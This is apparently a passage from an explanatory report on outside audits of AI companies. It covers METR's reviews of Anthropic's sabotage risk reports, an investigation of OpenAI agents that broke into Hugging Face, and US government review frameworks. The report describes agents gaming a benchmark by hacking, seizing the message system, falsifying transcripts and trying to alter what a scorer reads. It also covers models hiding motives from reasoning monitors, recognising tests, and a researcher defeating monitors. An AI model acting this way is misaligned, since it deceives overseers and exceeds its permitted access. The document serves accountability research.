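| Tests of the model | Earlier METR tests only | None on the main model |
| Secrecy | Mutual non-disclosure agreement | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms |
| Company's effect on the text | Reviewed it and changed nothing | Made redactions; METR also edited in response to its comments |

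### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might, without being told to, contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research or tampering with the training data of future models. It concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report in October 2025 alongside two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

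For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an unredacted draft of the internal review and samples of data from earlier tests. METR also saw the evidence behind Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4 had not crossed the company's own threshold for dangerous autonomy.

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. Anthropic had removed details of how it filters training data and trains models, how its models differ between generations, and how its internal research was going. It said that publishing these could help people misuse AI or reveal commercially sensitive information. METR agreed, and thought the public would gain little from the missing details. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each cut in the text, so readers know the rest is complete.

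Only two sets of redacted details mattered to METR's conclusions. One was an estimate of how much more computation, adjusted for better algorithms, went into training Opus 4 than earlier models, and the other was how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic's public report says that METR received this information. Readers still have to trust METR that the assessment also applies to Opus 4.1. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's computation estimates, so it had to rely on them.

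METR's questions exposed one important mistake. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and Anthropic relied partly on this text to spot bad intentions. A model penalised in training for suspicious reasoning may learn to hide it. Anthropic first told METR that pressure of this kind had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

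METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. The answers remain confidential.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, but it disagreed with Anthropic's argument on three significant points. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4 could not hide bad motives because it would have to plan the deception without writing anything down. METR replied that hiding a motive might require no planning, since training could teach a model never to mention it. METR also thought Anthropic had not explained how difficult it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or tamper with training data, which a current model might manage if the company took no precautions. Finally, the two disagreed about whether Opus 4 could recognise a test.

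An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, compared with 3 and 9 in the final version. Anthropic fixed many of the issues between the two versions. METR remained relatively unworried about the rest, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. That reason is less reassuring for later models.

METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on a later model, Opus 4.6. According to its review of the March version, Anthropic this time supplied five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. METR promised to update its opinion if Anthropic made further changes to the report that affected it. This is a useful safeguard because a company could otherwise obtain a favourable review and then rewrite the report.

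### What METR could establish about OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face. METR's two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, received more direct evidence than METR had received for the Anthropic review. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done and thought.

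At first METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In its drafts, METR pointed out the gaps this left, and OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a broader set. The new set included transcripts from agents that had used the main message board in the relevant week, whether or not the transcripts showed signs of an attack. METR could therefore study how agents came to join the attack or stay out of it.

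METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself, so it checked whether its data were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim, because even if METR had found all 100 transcripts, 3% could still have been missing by the rule of three.

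The records showed that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Nearly all were copies of an internal research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and their reasoning suggested that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the benchmark was scored.

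The agreed questions left out much of what the public might want to know. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. It also did not examine the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the research model, so METR could not test how it would have behaved in other circumstances.

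Some of the records might also have been altered. By July 19 agents had gained control of the system that stored the messages, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until July 20. METR thought tampering was unlikely but could not rule it out. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though the cases METR found were obvious.

Three people could not read so much material in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, with about $400,000 in free usage from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR found that it made errors and described malicious acts too charitably, and could not rule out that it had lied. Using a model from another company for part of the work might have revealed some of these faults.

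OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but METR's private report had more than 100. OpenAI also removed some information about how the research model was trained. METR said the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. It also admitted that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced its judgement during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its main findings.

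One reader commented under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a version posted on the discussion site LessWrong, that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". Another replied that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data. The first reader is right that the terms were not independent, because OpenAI set the limits and could cut the text. But METR described those limits in enough detail for readers to judge which findings depend on trusting OpenAI.

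OpenAI released its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the same day. It covers some of what METR could not examine. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings when their tools failed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the activity leading up to the break-in began in May.

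These admissions are more credible because they are unflattering, but METR did not check them. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to validate key findings. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's report contains almost none of the agents' actual reasoning. Readers depend on METR's extracts for that. State officials may learn more, because Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena, which has legal force, unlike METR's requests.

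### What the public can test for itself

Anyone with an account can test a released model, publish the results and let others repeat the test. With an open model, whose parameters can be downloaded, researchers can also study its internal workings. Outsiders can check some details of confidential investigations too. METR wrote that the agents were wrong to expect the benchmark's scorer to check how they had reached their answers. A reader on LessWrong pointed out that the benchmark's public code does include such a check, which OpenAI had not used, so the agents' assumption was reasonable. METR's report had not made this clear.

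Users of a commercial model see only the version on sale. Company reports add information that users could not get themselves, but *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that these reports rarely give enough detail for readers to know whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

Users could not have tested the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had never intended to release it. Companies have good reasons not to offer such models to everyone, since an unfinished one may lack safeguards. But a company's agents can do harm long before the public can examine them.

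Invited outsiders have begun to study this problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI. According to METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026), the researcher defeated the company's monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models, whose reasoning is monitored, to evade the monitors. No outsider could have run the experiment without Anthropic's cooperation.

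### Models that recognise a test

An honest company can still get misleading test results if the model can tell it is being tested. Anthropic relied heavily on tests in which Opus 4 had behaved well. METR's remaining significant disagreement was that Anthropic had been too confident that this good behaviour did not depend on the model recognising the tests. A model might learn to recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so reading the reasoning would not reveal the problem. METR recommended testing whether models can tell an evaluation from real use.

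In a related example from the Hugging Face transcripts, agents that expected a scorer to read their transcripts looked for ways to alter them. In an interview for Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this kind of deception as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software detected emissions tests and made its engines run cleaner during them. Regulators caught Volkswagen after researchers measured its cars on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI is to examine records of real use, which companies hold and rarely share.

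### Changes that followed outside tests

In 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Opus 4 because the model was so prone to deception. Anthropic released a later version and reported that it had largely fixed the problem. Anthropic's own staff had noticed similar behaviour in the early version, so Apollo's advice may not have been decisive.

Tests of safeguards have had clearer results. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that it had fixed two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent within one business day of CAISI reporting them. It also said it had made several changes after the UK AI Security Institute found weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. Both accounts come from OpenAI, and companies are more likely to publicise a flaw they have fixed than one they haven't.

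Unlike METR and Apollo, governments can also delay a release. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request to an American company before a launch. METR had also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, but the request to limit access came from the government.

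That same month, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, including Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality, so it had to switch off both models for everyone. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter on access to AI models says the government cited an undisclosed security concern and later described it as a narrow way around the models' safeguards. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30 after 18 days of private negotiation. The public cannot judge whether the flaw justified the shutdown and does not know what Anthropic did to end it.

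### Washington's unpublished framework

Meanwhile, the government was setting up a more regular process. On June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that asks developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the order rules out compulsory licensing, but companies may feel they have little choice about taking part.

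Officials completed the framework for these reviews by the end of July. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that they went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on August 4 but did not publish it. Sources told Axios that it covers only closed models and does not clearly define which of them count as state of the art (*Scoop*, 2026). The Next Web reported that the tests of hacking ability and the threshold for covering a model were classified. An official said that the framework itself was not classified, but that the government did not have to publicize everything unclassified.

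Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the document under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 relevant records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it did so despite an agreement with the group in September.

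Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of the withheld records. One is the seven-page framework, which the government withheld partly on national security grounds. Another is a draft of the executive order. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a model, and the government says these reveal confidential customer lists.

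Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If the hacking tests leaked, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers could learn which abilities the government looks for. Customer lists are ordinary commercial secrets. It is harder to see why none of the seven pages can be published. The government could black out the threshold and still reveal who makes the decisions and whether a company can challenge them. The national security exemption covers only classified information, so using it seems to conflict with the official's statement in August, unless someone has since classified the document.

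More than two dozen organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. In another U.S. Senate (2026) letter, Senator Ted Budd supported the government's security work but wrote that CAISI's published findings on the Chinese company DeepSeek help American businesses avoid unsafe models.

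### AVERI's levels of assurance

Miles Brundage left OpenAI and founded AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, to promote outside audits of AI companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, he and his co-authors propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much an audit's conclusion is worth. The last column gives their estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment:

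| Level | Duration | What auditors see | What they could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks | Answers from several versions of a model, some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | Already |
| 2: moderate | Months | Partial view inside systems, sample logs, decision records, staff interviews | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
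| 3: high | Years | All models, staff and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

The authors recommend level 1 audits for frontier AI in general and level 2 audits soon for the leading companies. METR's review of Anthropic lasted longer than a typical level 1 audit but still relied heavily on the company's statements. The OpenAI investigation had the kind of direct evidence that level 2 requires, but that evidence concerned a single incident.

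The Hugging Face attack supports AVERI's argument that auditors should examine whole companies, because an audit limited to GPT-5.6 Sol would have missed the research model that did most of the damage. But the scheme would be expensive, and several of its authors work for METR, Apollo or other organisations that could gain business from it. Its top level would also require companies to open almost everything to outsiders, which few are likely to accept voluntarily.

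### What the rules require

Neither California nor New York requires AI companies to undergo such audits. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the largest developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A company can comply by reporting that it used none. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes and justifies the redactions. The law doesn't require an outsider to confirm that the redactions are reasonable, as METR did for Anthropic.

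New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach and requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to do so. Companies that sign agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find suitable evaluators. The second exception could become a loophole, though companies must search for evaluators before using it.

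The code also addresses researchers who test models after release. Those who try to get around safeguards risk losing their accounts or being sued, as do researchers who collect platform data. Signatories promise to give some outside evaluators free access and not to sue researchers who follow the code's conditions. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues had proposed that companies also agree not to suspend good-faith researchers who report flaws responsibly.

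Companies reasonably object that criminals could pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants, much as national regulators vet researchers who request platform data under the Digital Services Act. Consumer Reports proposes legal protection for American auditors that would not depend on each company's promise.
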